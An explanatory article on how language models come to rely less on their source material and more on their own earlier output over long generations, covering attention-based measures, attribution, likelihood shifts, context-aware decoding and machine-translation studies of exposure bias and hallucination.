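# How reliance on source evidence decays over long model generations

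## What reliance on a source means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, predicting at each step which piece is likely to come next. People usually give it material to work from, such as a contract to summarize, a sentence to translate, a photograph, or the result of a database search. This material is the model's source. Each new piece of text depends on both the source and what the model has already written. Over a long output, the model may come to rely less on the source and more on its own earlier text. This matters for agents, which are systems in which a model takes many actions in a row, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's fortieth action should reflect what its tools returned, not only what the model wrote about those results at step ten.

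### How a model writes

The pieces are called tokens. A token is roughly a word, though a rare word may take several. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, show how "This is preposterous!" might split into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In autoregressive generation, software repeatedly picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

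In symbols, the network calculates

p(y_t | source, prefix)

where y_t is the token at position t and the prefix is everything the model has written before it. The context is all the material the network can see at that step. It also includes the user's question and instructions, which the notation leaves out because they stay the same from start to finish. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. Ordinary generation never goes back to change a token. A model can write a correction further on, but the mistake stays in the prefix and goes on feeding into every later calculation.

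Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and at every step each head assigns a weight to each position it can attend to. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by their weights and adds up the results. As the prefix grows, more tokens share the same total weight, so a source of fixed length tends to receive less of it, an effect called dilution.

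### Three claims that often run together

People who say that a model "loses track of its source" may mean that any of three quantities has fallen. Attention share is the fraction of attention weight that lands on the source. Reliance is how much the next token would change if someone changed or removed the source but kept the prefix the same. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in the output. Much of the confusion on this topic arises because people can easily mistake a fall in attention share for a fall in faithfulness.

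Suppose a model is writing a long company profile from a document that gives the founding year as 1962. When the year first comes up, it isn't in the prefix, so the model has to get it from the document (or from memory, a complication discussed below). When the year comes up again twenty paragraphs later, the model can ignore the document and still get it right by copying 1962 from the prefix. But if the model had first written 1926, copying from the prefix would repeat the error, leaving the profile with two unsupported claims that both come from one misreading.

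In both cases, the model relies on the prefix at the second mention and hardly at all on the source. This does harm only if the token it wrote twenty paragraphs earlier was wrong. Low reliance late in an output is therefore not a fault in itself, but it removes the chance to correct an earlier error. The document still says 1962, and using it would have corrected the mistake.

Faithfulness can also fail while reliance is high. Suppose the document mentions that the company moved its headquarters in 1971, and the profile gives 1971 as the founding year. If deleting the document removes "1971" from the output, the model relied on the document, even though the document does not support the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the parts of a source that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the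 parts that support it. For a misread fact, contributive attribution finds the misread sentence, but corroborative attribution may find nothing.

Attention to the source can also fall while reliance on it holds steady. Llama-2-7B, a small model used in many of these studies, has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). If only a few heads retrieve the year from the document, their attention to it will barely affect the average over all 1,024.

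### Holding the prefix fixed

The definition of reliance requires the prefix to stay the same. If an experimenter gives a model two different documents and lets it write freely, it will write two different texts, and any later difference between the runs might come from the documents or only from the texts it wrote. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) avoids this problem by following both prompts with the same human-written continuation and comparing the network's internal states along it. Feeding a model a fixed text as its prefix is called teacher forcing.

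Teacher forcing began as a training method in which the network predicts each token from the real text before it, never from its own output. When the model later generates text, it has to continue from its own tokens, some of which are wrong. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a plausible reason why a model might rely on a prefix that contains errors. In most documents, a date given as 1962 on the first page is still 1962 on the tenth, so copying the earlier mention usually gives the right prediction. Copying causes trouble only when the earlier mention is the model's own mistake, and correct training prefixes contain few examples of that. Later training on the model's own outputs should reduce the mismatch, though how much it does so has to be measured.

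A teacher-forced test isolates the effect of the source at each position, but usually on a clean prefix, where low reliance does no harm. Free generation shows the failure people worry about, but makes its cause harder to identify. As a compromise, some designs hold constant a prefix that the model itself wrote, including any errors.

### Attention share and the lookback ratio

Attention share is the easiest measure to collect, since the network already computes the weights. It is the total weight on the source tokens at each step, averaged over heads and layers and plotted along the output. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) uses a similar measure for attention to the prompt. In some long outputs, this attention falls to near zero, and the text stops or goes off topic. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, attention spikes abnormally around token 750, just before the model stops following the planned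 order of sections. The paper treats these patterns as diagnostic and correlational, which seems right, since the changes in attention accompany the failures but might not cause them.

The best-known attention measure is the lookback ratio, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Lookback Lens* (2024). For one head at one step, let A(context) be the average weight per token on the material in the prompt, and A(new) the average weight per token on what the model has written. Then

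lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

The lookback ratio uses averages per token, so it can change while the source's share of attention stays constant, and vice versa. Reading a lookback curve as a curve of attention share therefore gives the wrong picture of dilution. With a 1,000-token source and a head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens, the source's share falls from 91 percent after 100 tokens of output to 50 percent after 1,000, while the lookback ratio stays at 0.5. If a head instead always puts exactly half its weight on the source, the share stays constant, but the lookback ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.5 over the same stretch because the other half is spread over more and more new tokens.

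Chuang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect unsupported statements from the lookback ratios of all the heads. For data, they had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported spans. With the spans marked out in advance, a classifier trained on the answers and tested on the summaries scored 85.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, against 83.6 for the best classifier that used the network's internal vectors. The lookback classifier's score dropped to 66.1 with a sliding window of eight tokens, which is closer to real use.

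On some individual heads, more attention to the source went with truthful text, while on others more attention to the model's own text did. Keeping only the 100 heads with the strongest link of the first kind gave a score of 75.4, keeping only the 100 with the strongest link of the second kind gave 74.4, and keeping the 100 most informative heads of either kind gave 82.8. Chuang and colleagues guess that the second group keeps the text consistent with itself. That fits the company profile, where the model can get the year right by looking back at the "1962" it already wrote. A fall in attention to the source, averaged over heads, could therefore go with either more or less faithful text.

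Several later detectors build on the lookback ratio, and some have moved past it:

- *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) splits the context into four segments (system prompt, question, response trigger and earlier output) and computes a ratio for each.
- *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that the original seemed to struggle on tasks with longer inputs, and looks only at attention on the output text.
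- Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared the ratios for one unsupported token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, head by matching head, and found a correlation of 0.04. Heads with the same address do different jobs in different models. Their own monitor reads whole attention maps as a graph and ignores the order of the heads. On models it had not seen in training it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 points.

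The old measure is still useful, though. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a version of Lookback Lens running on Qwen3-14B scored 0.838 on text from open-source models, slightly above the 0.819 scored by the paper's newer features, and combining the two raised the score to 0.866.

### Why attention weight is weak evidence of use

Attention only has to correlate with errors to be useful in a detector. That correlation is not enough to show that a model relies on a source, and there are good reasons to doubt that raw attention weights can show this.

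An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, and later layers transform the result before it reaches the output. A large weight therefore has no effect if the later layers don't use the vector it multiplies. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the effect of a stretch of source text on a token's score as a sum over layers. To a first approximation, each term is the size of the change the source makes at that layer, times the sensitivity of the score to changes there, times the cosine of the angle between the two. The source's effect can therefore vanish because the terms are small or because they have opposite signs and cancel. In the models they tested, the changes grew with depth while the sensitivity shrank, so the source mattered most in the middle-to-late layers, a pattern that averaging over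 all layers obscures.

Trained models also often put much of their attention on the first token of the context, whatever that token is. Xiang points out that these "attention sinks" receive attention without carrying any information specific to the prompt. If the source comes first, the sink inflates the source's share of attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that LLaMA-3.2-1B put about 3.7 times as much attention on a token 100 places back as on one 5 places back, because the more distant token was the first in the text.

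The attention share can also understate reliance on the source, because it doesn't count source information that arrives indirectly. A late token may attend to a token in the prefix whose internal vector already holds information from the source, a path Xiang calls relay.

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output predates today's models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights agreed only weakly with the effect of deleting words and with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. They also found very different attention weights that left a model's output almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and they offered other tests of whether attention is informative, including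 a small diagnostic network. Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained text classifiers for *Is Attention Interpretable?* and took a middle position, calling attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Those experiments mostly concerned classifiers. Dangal and Shakya studied the question in small models that generate text. Average attention to tokens 95 positions back was 81 to 91 percent lower than to tokens 5 positions back. When they forced the models to put 16 to 24 percent more attention on grammatical tokens such as prepositions and commas, predictions did not improve overall in any of the four models. This test was narrow because it moved attention toward grammar rather than toward the facts the model needed.

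They also report that the rate of attention loss does not predict how well a model picks out a fact from among distractors. Their main comparison, between OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, seems to contradict this, because OPT lost attention more slowly and also retrieved better (84 percent against 58.5 percent at a distance of 80 tokens). The evidence within each model is stronger. LLaMA's retrieval rose from 35.5 percent at 10 tokens to 58.5 percent at 80, while its attention fell steeply over that range. But the layout of the test also changed the spacing between the facts, so this result is only suggestive.

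### Attribution

Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the input tokens. Some work backward through the network, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which translation researchers often use. Others delete parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes.

ContextCite is of the second kind. It takes a statement the model has already written and splits the source into sentences. It then deletes random subsets of those sentences, recalculates the probability of the statement each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. In one example the source had 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough, and two sentences had nearly all the weight.

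Repeating this for every statement takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights could predict the effect of deletion. Weights averaged over heads predicted it poorly for some models, particularly Phi-3.5-mini. But when the researchers learned a separate coefficient for each head, using 2,000 training examples with 32 deletions each, the weighted attention did about as well as running many deletions on each new example. Attention therefore carries information about reliance, but deletions are needed to learn which heads to use. For studying how reliance decays over long generations, this is probably the most useful development since the lookback ratio.

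Attribution can show which sentence a statement came from, and hence whether the model drew on the right one. It works less well when the same information appears in both the source and the prefix. If both contain "1962", deleting the source alone has little effect on a later mention of the year, so attribution assigns the source almost no credit, even though the year originally came from it. A full trace would connect the later mention to the earlier one, and the earlier one to the source. Attribution that covers only the source document misses the connection between the two mentions.

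### Removing or altering the source partway through

The direct test of reliance is to let the model write up to some point, remove or change the source, and see what the model writes next. Repeating this at several points in the output measures reliance as a function of position.

Chen and colleagues did this with real errors. They took answers from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written text with the unsupported spans marked, cut each answer off just before an unsupported fact, and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue from there. With the evidence in place, the models chose the supported fact about 62 percent of the time. When the researchers blocked what attention carries over from the evidence, that fell to between 8 and 14 percent, so the source still strongly influenced what came next, even where a model had originally gone wrong. They also amplified the evidence's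 contribution at points where a model was choosing the wrong fact. At four times the normal strength, the model chose the supported token in 32.5 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a push of the same size in a random direction. They interpret these results to mean that a network can represent the evidence internally, but too weakly for it to decide the output.

Measured reliance depends on how one removes the source. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, note that the usual "no source" prompt changes two things, because deleting the passage also means rewriting the instruction that refers to it. They tested the two changes separately on six models, substituting another question's passage in one test and the opposite instruction in the other. Changing the passage had a median of 22 times the effect of changing the instruction, measured by how much less probable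 the model's own answer became. The passage accounted for about 85 percent of the usual contrast, so older results that deleted it are roughly right, but a swap is cleaner because it keeps the length, position and style of the source and changes only the content. For a single fact, a smaller edit is better still, such as changing 1962 to 1975 in the document halfway through the generation and checking which year the model writes.

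The experimenter must also decide whether to remove the source's influence on the internal vectors of the prefix tokens, which were computed partly from the source. Deleting the source and rerunning the whole text removes this influence, so the test measures everything the source adds beyond the written words of the prefix. If the experimenter only stops new tokens from attending to the source, information from it can still reach them through those vectors, and the test measures only the effect of direct attention to the source. This difference alone could produce different decay curves for the same model in two studies.

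### The likelihood shift

Deleting the source and checking whether the output changes is a coarse test, since a probability can move a long way without changing which token wins. The likelihood shift records the movement itself:

shift = log p(y_t | source, prefix) − log p(y_t | prefix)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, the first "1962" in the profile, an early token, might have probability 0.60 when the model has the source and 0.15 when it does not. The shift is log(0.60/0.15) = log 4, about 1.39 nats. At the second mention, the probability is still 0.60 with the source but rises to 0.50 without it, because the prefix now contains the year. The shift is then log(0.60/0.50) = log 1.2, about 0.18 nats.

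By this measure reliance has fallen by almost 90%, yet the correct token is exactly as probable as before, because the shift measures the difference between two probabilities, not how high they are. A low value late in an output means that the model could have predicted the token about as well without the source at that point, which is harmless if the prefix is right.

The measured effect also depends on which token is scored. Suppose the prefix says 1926 but the source says 1962. The model might give "1926" a probability of 0.85 with the source and 0.95 without it, a shift of −0.11 nats, and "1962" a probability of 0.10 with the source and 0.01 without it, a shift of 2.30 nats. Scoring only "1926", the token the model wrote, would suggest that the source has almost no effect. Scoring "1962" shows that the source makes the token it supports ten times as likely, although the model still strongly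 favors "1926".

The same contrast can steer the output as well as measure it. Shi, Han and colleagues did this in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) with a method they call context-aware decoding. At each step the model calculates its probabilities twice, with and without the source and always on the same prefix, and samples the next token in proportion to

p(y_t | source, prefix) × [p(y_t | source, prefix) / p(y_t | prefix)]^α

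The logarithm of the bracket is the likelihood shift, and α sets its weight. In the 1926 case with α = 1, "1926" gets 0.85 × 0.85/0.95, or 0.76, and "1962" gets 0.10 × 10, or 1.0. After rescaling, the right year, 1962, becomes more probable than 1926.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a deliberately substituted answer. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6 percent of the time under ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with the contrast. Substituted answers also help separate reliance on the source from memory. If a model learned in training that the company dates from 1962, it may write the year correctly without using the source or prefix, and the shift will be small even at the first mention. If the document gives a false year instead, the model can't produce that year from memory.

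Later methods have mostly tried to limit the side effects, since a contrast that corrects an answer when the model's memory and the passage disagree can spoil one when they agree. AdaCAD ties the strength of the contrast to how far the model's probabilities with and without the source diverge. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, add a gate that keeps the model's answer without the source whenever the model is confident in it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) objects more fundamentally that these methods presume the source is trustworthy, when an answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong.

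The newest version, by Lee and colleagues, contrasts the passage and the instruction separately. It gained 7.2 points over ordinary sampling on passages that contradict the model's memory and 0.8 on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 on the first and lost 2.1 on the second. The matched swap, which Chen and colleagues also use, is worth keeping for measurement. It compares the real source with an altered one of the same shape, on the same prefix, and adds up the shifts along the response. Most of the published figures are averages over short answers, so they show that the contrast detects a real effect but do not by themselves show how it changes over several thousand tokens.

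### Faithfulness by position

The last measure is based on the output text rather than the network's internals. A person or another model breaks the output into claims, checks each one against the source and records its position in the output. Summarization researchers sometimes divide the output into five equal parts and compare their scores. Automatic checking is workable. In a pilot on 70 summaries, Chuang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones 97 percent of the time.

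This measure comes closest to what a user cares about, but it is the least able to identify causes. A rising rate of unsupported claims might mean that reliance has fallen. It might equally mean that the model misread the source once, at the start, and repeated the same wrong "1926" four more times. The rate can also rise because conclusions come at the end of a text and generalize, and a generalization is harder to support from a document than a date is. A flat curve does not show that reliance has held up, because a model that copies from its own correct earlier text will score well to the end.

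### Two problems that look similar

A model can also fail on a long source before it has written anything. Dangal and Shakya summarize two well-known examples. In "lost in the middle", models retrieve facts from the middle of a long input less accurately than facts from either end. In "context rot", performance across 18 leading models declined well before the input reached its nominal maximum length. Both are problems with reading a long input, whereas decay over the output is the claim that the same source, in the same place, has less effect after the model has written more.

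The effects of a long input and of the model's own text are hard to separate because every token of output also lengthens the context and pushes the source further back. It would help to ask the same question straight after the source, after the source plus 5,000 tokens of unrelated filler, and after the source plus 5,000 tokens of the model's own writing on the subject. The drop from the first condition to the second is a long-input effect, and any further drop in the third comes from the model's own text. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that results from one kind of experiment on the source do not carry over to another, because moving a passage tests sensitivity to position, emphasizing it tests whether the model can find it, and removing it depends on a rule about which sources to trust.

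The other problem is that the source is sometimes no longer in the model's input. Every model has a maximum context length, and the software that runs agents often drops old tool results or replaces them with summaries to save space. The model then calculates only p(y_t | prefix), so its reliance on the missing text is zero for reasons unrelated to attention or habit. The result can look identical to decay. For example, an agent may misstate a file's contents at step forty after reporting them correctly at step five. But restoring the text may be enough to fix this. The only way to tell the two apart is to check the exact input the model received at that step, and a study of decay that has not done so may be measuring the effect of the software removing text.

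## Translation, within a sentence and across a document

Translation is a good setting for measuring how a model balances its source against its own text. In the simplest case, the source is a single sentence that stays in the model's input throughout generation, so software can't have dropped it partway. Nearly every word of a correct translation should also trace back to that sentence. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, were the first to explicitly measure how much the source sentence and the prefix (the words already generated) each contributed, relative to the other, to each translated word. The source's share fell as the translation went on. Later work has mostly examined whether that decline does any harm.

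### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation comes from image recognition, where it traces a network's decision back to individual pixels. In translation, it starts from the score of the network's top-ranked next token and passes that score backward, layer by layer, until all of it is divided among the input tokens. Each token's share is its relevance.

At each layer, every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Let z_ij be the input that neuron i sends to neuron j, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. Leaving out a constant term, neuron i receives

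R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺

where the plus sign means that negative inputs count as zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 has inputs of 3, 1 and −2, the positive inputs add up to 4. The first input neuron gets three quarters of the relevance, or 0.6, the second gets 0.2 and the third gets nothing. The amounts passed down add up to 0.8 again. This is the conservation rule: the total relevance is the same before and after every step. Some operations, such as the one that computes attention weights, do not fit the formula. Voita and colleagues replace these with a straight-line approximation and divide the credit on that basis.

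The translation networks they studied have two parts. An encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into vectors, and a decoder writes the translation, drawing in every layer on both the prefix and the encoder's vectors. On the way back, some relevance therefore leaks from each decoder layer into the encoder and ends up on source tokens, while the rest ends up on prefix tokens. There is nowhere else for it to go. If the total is set to 1, then at every step t

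R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source gets a relevance of 1 by definition.

Relevance can differ from reliance because the source and prefix shares must add up to 1. The source's share can fall because the prefix contributes more, even if changing the source would alter the next token as much as before. The formula also ignores negative inputs, so it misses cases where the source counts against a word. Voita and colleagues tried giving negative inputs equal weight, but judged by eye that the resulting patterns were not reasonable.

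### The falling share

They trained a network on one million English–French sentence pairs and tested it on 1,000 more. Every test pair had 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so the average at each step covered the same stage of a sentence. The source's share declined during translation, then dropped sharply at the last token, which marks the end of the sentence. That drop makes sense because a finished sentence in the prefix is a strong sign that the translation should end. Pairs of other lengths showed the same patterns.

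Voita and colleagues also give a harmless explanation for the gradual decline. As the prefix grows, the model is less uncertain about which source words to use next and has more to do to keep the sentence fluent. For example, when translating "the green table" into French, a model that has written "la table" still needs the source for the color, but it can infer the feminine ending of "verte" from the prefix.

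In an encoder-decoder network, the fall in reliance on the source must come from how strongly the network learns in training to use the source and the prefix, not from dilution. The decoder attends to each through a separate softmax, the function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Adding ten words to the prefix therefore takes weight only from other prefix words, and the source tokens still share a full unit of attention. (In the decoder-only networks behind most chatbots, source and prefix compete for weight in a single softmax, which a later section covers.)

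Networks trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, generally gave the source a higher share and concentrated it on fewer source tokens. The main results come from the network trained on one million pairs, so they probably understate how much a well-trained system relies on its source.

The source's share also depends on the type of prefix. Voita and colleagues found that it was higher with prefixes the network had generated than with prefixes from human translations. They suggest that machine translations are easier to continue because they have fewer rare words and simpler syntax, and stay closer to the source's word order. The result counts against the idea that a model's own text draws it away from the source just because the text is its own. When the researchers supplied the opening of an unrelated French sentence instead, the source's share fell sharply, even if the opening was a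 single token. The remaining share was also spread widely over the source sentence, with little sign that the network had identified the words to translate next.

### Whether exposure bias causes hallucination

One explanation is exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020) proposed in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* that teacher forcing leaves networks relying too much on earlier words, and that this contributes to hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source).

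One study trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on legal, IT and religious texts and on film subtitles. One test sentence, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" matches the negation in the German, but the system appears to have continued from there as a medical text would.

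To see how general this was, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the system gave to the words of the correct translation and to the words of a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. Each word's probability was conditioned on the earlier words of the same sentence. The system gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only at the first few steps. After that, the probabilities were similar, so once a translation had started wrong, the source did little to make the rest of the wrong sentence improbable. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the distractors' medical language was more familiar to the system than the language of the correct translations, and that alone would have raised the distractors' scores.

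The same pattern explains an old puzzle in translation, which is that considering more candidate translations can make the result worse. Systems usually search for a good output by keeping several partial translations at each step. A hallucination has low probability at the start, so a narrow search discards it. A wide search may keep it until the later steps, where it is not much less probable than a correct translation. In one of Wang and Sennrich's systems, the share of unfamiliar sentences that produced hallucinations rose from 27 percent with a single candidate to 39 percent with 50.

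If teacher forcing is the cause, a different form of training should help. In minimum risk training, the network writes several complete translations of a sentence (here, four), a program scores them against a human translation, and training makes the better ones more probable. The network therefore learns from prefixes it wrote itself, including bad ones. On unfamiliar text, this cut the share of hallucinated translations from 35 to 29 percent in one pair of systems and from 33 to 26 percent in another. On medical text, where only 1 or 2 percent of translations were hallucinated under standard training, minimum risk training did not consistently improve quality.

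Minimum risk training also changes the goal from predicting the next word to producing a good sentence, so these results alone don't show that its effect comes from using the source more. But when Voita and colleagues compared networks on random prefixes, the source's share was highest in the one trained with minimum risk training. Replacing a tenth of the prefix tokens with random ones during ordinary training also raised the source's share. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that exposure bias causes some hallucinations. It can hardly be the main cause, since about a quarter of translations of unfamiliar text were still hallucinated after minimum risk training.

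### Evidence that models recover

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted that exposure bias does much damage. They gave a language model trained on Wikipedia a 20-word prompt, followed by a prefix taken either from the real article or from the model's own writing, and had it write 20 more words. If errors accumulate, the continuation should be better after the real text, and the difference should grow with the length of the prefix.

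The difference was small and did not grow. On automatic measures, real prefixes brought a gain of about 1 or 2 percent, whether they were 20 words long or 100. Human raters saw a difference of about 1 percent in quality and 3 percent in how well the continuation fitted what came before. Replacing 30 percent of the prefix's words with random ones did more damage, lowering the quality score by around 10 percent, but the damage shrank as the model wrote more, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

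This is good evidence about fluency but little evidence about reliance on a source, because there was no source. These measures count a model as recovered if it follows a scrambled prefix with ordinary Wikipedia prose, whatever the prose is about. "Do not drive or use machines" would also count as a recovery, because it is fluent English.

He and colleagues acknowledge that translation might differ, and they ran a small German–English trial, forcing the first three tokens of the translation and leaving the source intact. For a sentence meaning "as soon as the judge saw me", three random tokens led to "still take open action as the judge saw me", so the model recovered the content. For a sentence meaning "this is what I'm going to show you", the result was "told ct happening to you now", which lost the idea of showing. They printed only a few examples and did not score them.

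The two sides conflict less than they seem to. That trial used the same kind of sentences the system had been trained on, and Wang and Sennrich's systems also rarely hallucinated on familiar text. Plausibly, a translation recovers from a bad start only when the network can interpret the source well. If so, a wrong prefix does less harm when the competing signal from the source is stronger.

### Hallucinations with a high source share

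A weakness of the random-prefix experiments is that the researchers, rather than the model, supplied the wrong text. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied hallucinations that a network produced itself in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered English sentences slightly, by misspelling words, changing capitals or inserting a word at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which this turned a decent Chinese translation into an unrelated one.

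The source's share of relevance was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations. It should have been lower if they came from neglecting the source. The clearest difference was that relevance stayed on the same few source words, especially those near the beginning, at almost every step, instead of moving from one source word to another as the sentence proceeds, as it does in good translations.

Xu and colleagues built a small detector from these patterns and tested it on hallucinations in translations of undamaged text. It scored 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese, where guessing would score 50. Most of its success came from measuring how little the pattern of source credit changed between steps. It scored only about 70 when it used attention weights in place of relevance.

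So the source's share can be high even when a network fails to translate it. This weakens the simplest reading of Voita and colleagues' curve, in which a lower source share means a greater danger of hallucination. The share adds up all the source tokens, so it can be the same for a translation that works through the sentence and one stuck on its first three words. Xu and colleagues studied only severe cases, in which a large part of the output had nothing to do with the source. Smaller errors, such as one wrong name, may show a different pattern.

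### When the source has not arrived yet

Simultaneous translation deliberately limits the source available to the system, which starts writing before the speaker has finished. Under a common scheme called wait-k, the system reads k source words, writes one word, and then alternates between reading one word and writing one. With k = 1, it often has to write a word before reading the part of the sentence that determines it.

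Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, measured what the system uses in that position. They disconnected one source word or one prefix word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the next word moved. Their ratio is

(largest change from removing a prefix word) / (largest change from removing a source word)

This ratio measures reliance more closely than relevance does because it comes from deleting words, but it considers only the most influential word in the source and in the prefix. A ratio above 1 means that some prefix word mattered more than any source word.

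They counted an output word as hallucinated if a word-alignment program could not match it to any source word that had arrived by then. From German to English, the rate was 31.3 percent with k = 1, 15.2 percent with k = 9, and 11.5 percent when the system read the whole sentence first. The last figure probably overstates the error, because good translations also contain grammatical words with no counterpart in the source. Matched words mostly had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, meaning the source and prefix had about equal influence. Unmatched words tended to have high ratios, most strongly when k was small.

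Heavy reliance on the prefix may be a result of missing source information rather than the cause of hallucination. If the German verb has not arrived, the system can only guess it from what it has already written, which produces a high ratio. Zhong and colleagues also intervened, which gives better evidence about cause. During training, they replaced some correct prefix words with the system's own predictions, a technique called scheduled sampling. The system then used the prefix less, and hallucinations fell, but only from 31.3 to 30.9 percent with k = 1 and from 15.2 to 13.8 percent with k = 9. The method reduced hallucinated words with high ratios but increased those with low ones, so using the prefix less evidently does not guarantee better use of the source.

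### Later sentences in a document

Everything so far concerns outputs of a few dozen tokens. When a system translates a whole document in one pass, the prefix can run to thousands of tokens, and later sentences may be translated less well. Comparing early and late sentences wouldn't show whether length is the cause, since the late ones may be harder to translate.

Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, avoided the problem by translating the same sentences at different positions. They took English sentences from the final parts of long TED talks and cut the talks into pieces of different lengths, so a sentence might come near the start of one piece and more than a thousand tokens into another. Each sentence received seven French translations, which they scored with COMET, an automatic measure trained to predict human judgments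 of translation quality.

In nearly every comparison that showed a clear difference, the earlier position was better, but the size of the difference varied. For TowerBase, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, most steps to a later position lowered the COMET score by at most 5 points out of 100, but the step to the furthest position lowered it by about 26.

A drop that steep suggests breakdown more than gradual decay, and the outputs support this. Peng and colleagues counted translations that repeated a long string of words, usually toward the end. For TowerBase, the rate was 1 percent in pieces of 256 tokens, 30 percent at 1,024 and 64 percent at 2,048. The other system, NLLB, a much smaller encoder-decoder, also tended to stop early and leave text out. A model in a repetition loop continues its own recent output and makes no progress through the source, so this is an extreme case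 of the prefix outweighing the source. But we can learn little from this about whether a model that is still translating normally relies less on its source.

The cause is also uncertain, since the design doesn't separate the effects of long input and long output. TowerBase's translation training consisted mostly of isolated sentences, and high position numbers were rare in the networks' training. Peng and colleagues tried to correct the shortage of high position numbers by shifting the numbering during fine-tuning so that all positions occurred equally often. This helped NLLB a little and TowerBase hardly at all.

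### A very small effect in larger models

Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, looked for the same effect in DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, two much larger models released in 2025. They used about 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia, each with nine machine translations into French and a final version corrected by people. When a model translated a whole document, they counted the tokens it had processed before each sentence, including the prompt, any reasoning and the translation so far.

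Marmonier and colleagues could not move sentences around as Peng and colleagues had, so they controlled for difficulty by subtraction. Four of the nine translations came from older systems that translate each sentence separately, so a sentence's position cannot affect their output. They subtracted the average score of those four from the whole-document model's score on each sentence. If a sentence is hard for every system, both numbers are low and the difference stays about the same. If only the whole-document model does worse late in the text, the difference falls.

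They then calculated Kendall's tau between position and this difference. Tau is the proportion of all sentence pairs in which the later sentence scored higher minus the proportion in which it scored lower. For DeepSeek-R1, tau was −0.0325 before the subtraction and −0.0295 after it. Excluding ties, the later sentence scored lower in about 51.5 percent of pairs. With thousands of sentences, even a trend this small is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). For Llama 4 Scout with its standard instructions, the subtraction strengthened the trend from −0.022 to −0.043. Tau stayed below 0.05 in magnitude in every setting, and Marmonier and colleagues judge the practical effect negligible.

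Another of their results fits that judgment. Llama 4 Scout scored about the same on COMET (maximum 1 here) when it translated whole documents (0.895) as when it translated single segments with up to five preceding source sentences for context (0.898).

The better result may owe as much to shorter documents as to stronger models, since the corpus averages about 30 sentences per article and few of these translations were as long as a full TED talk. Tau also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would hardly change if one late sentence in a hundred were complete nonsense, though a reader would notice. The subtraction may also hide a little of the effect. The four older systems use no context, so if later sentences depend more on earlier ones, those systems' scores fall with position and make the whole-document model look better by comparison. None of this suggests a large hidden decline,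 but the result covers only one language pair and one kind of text.

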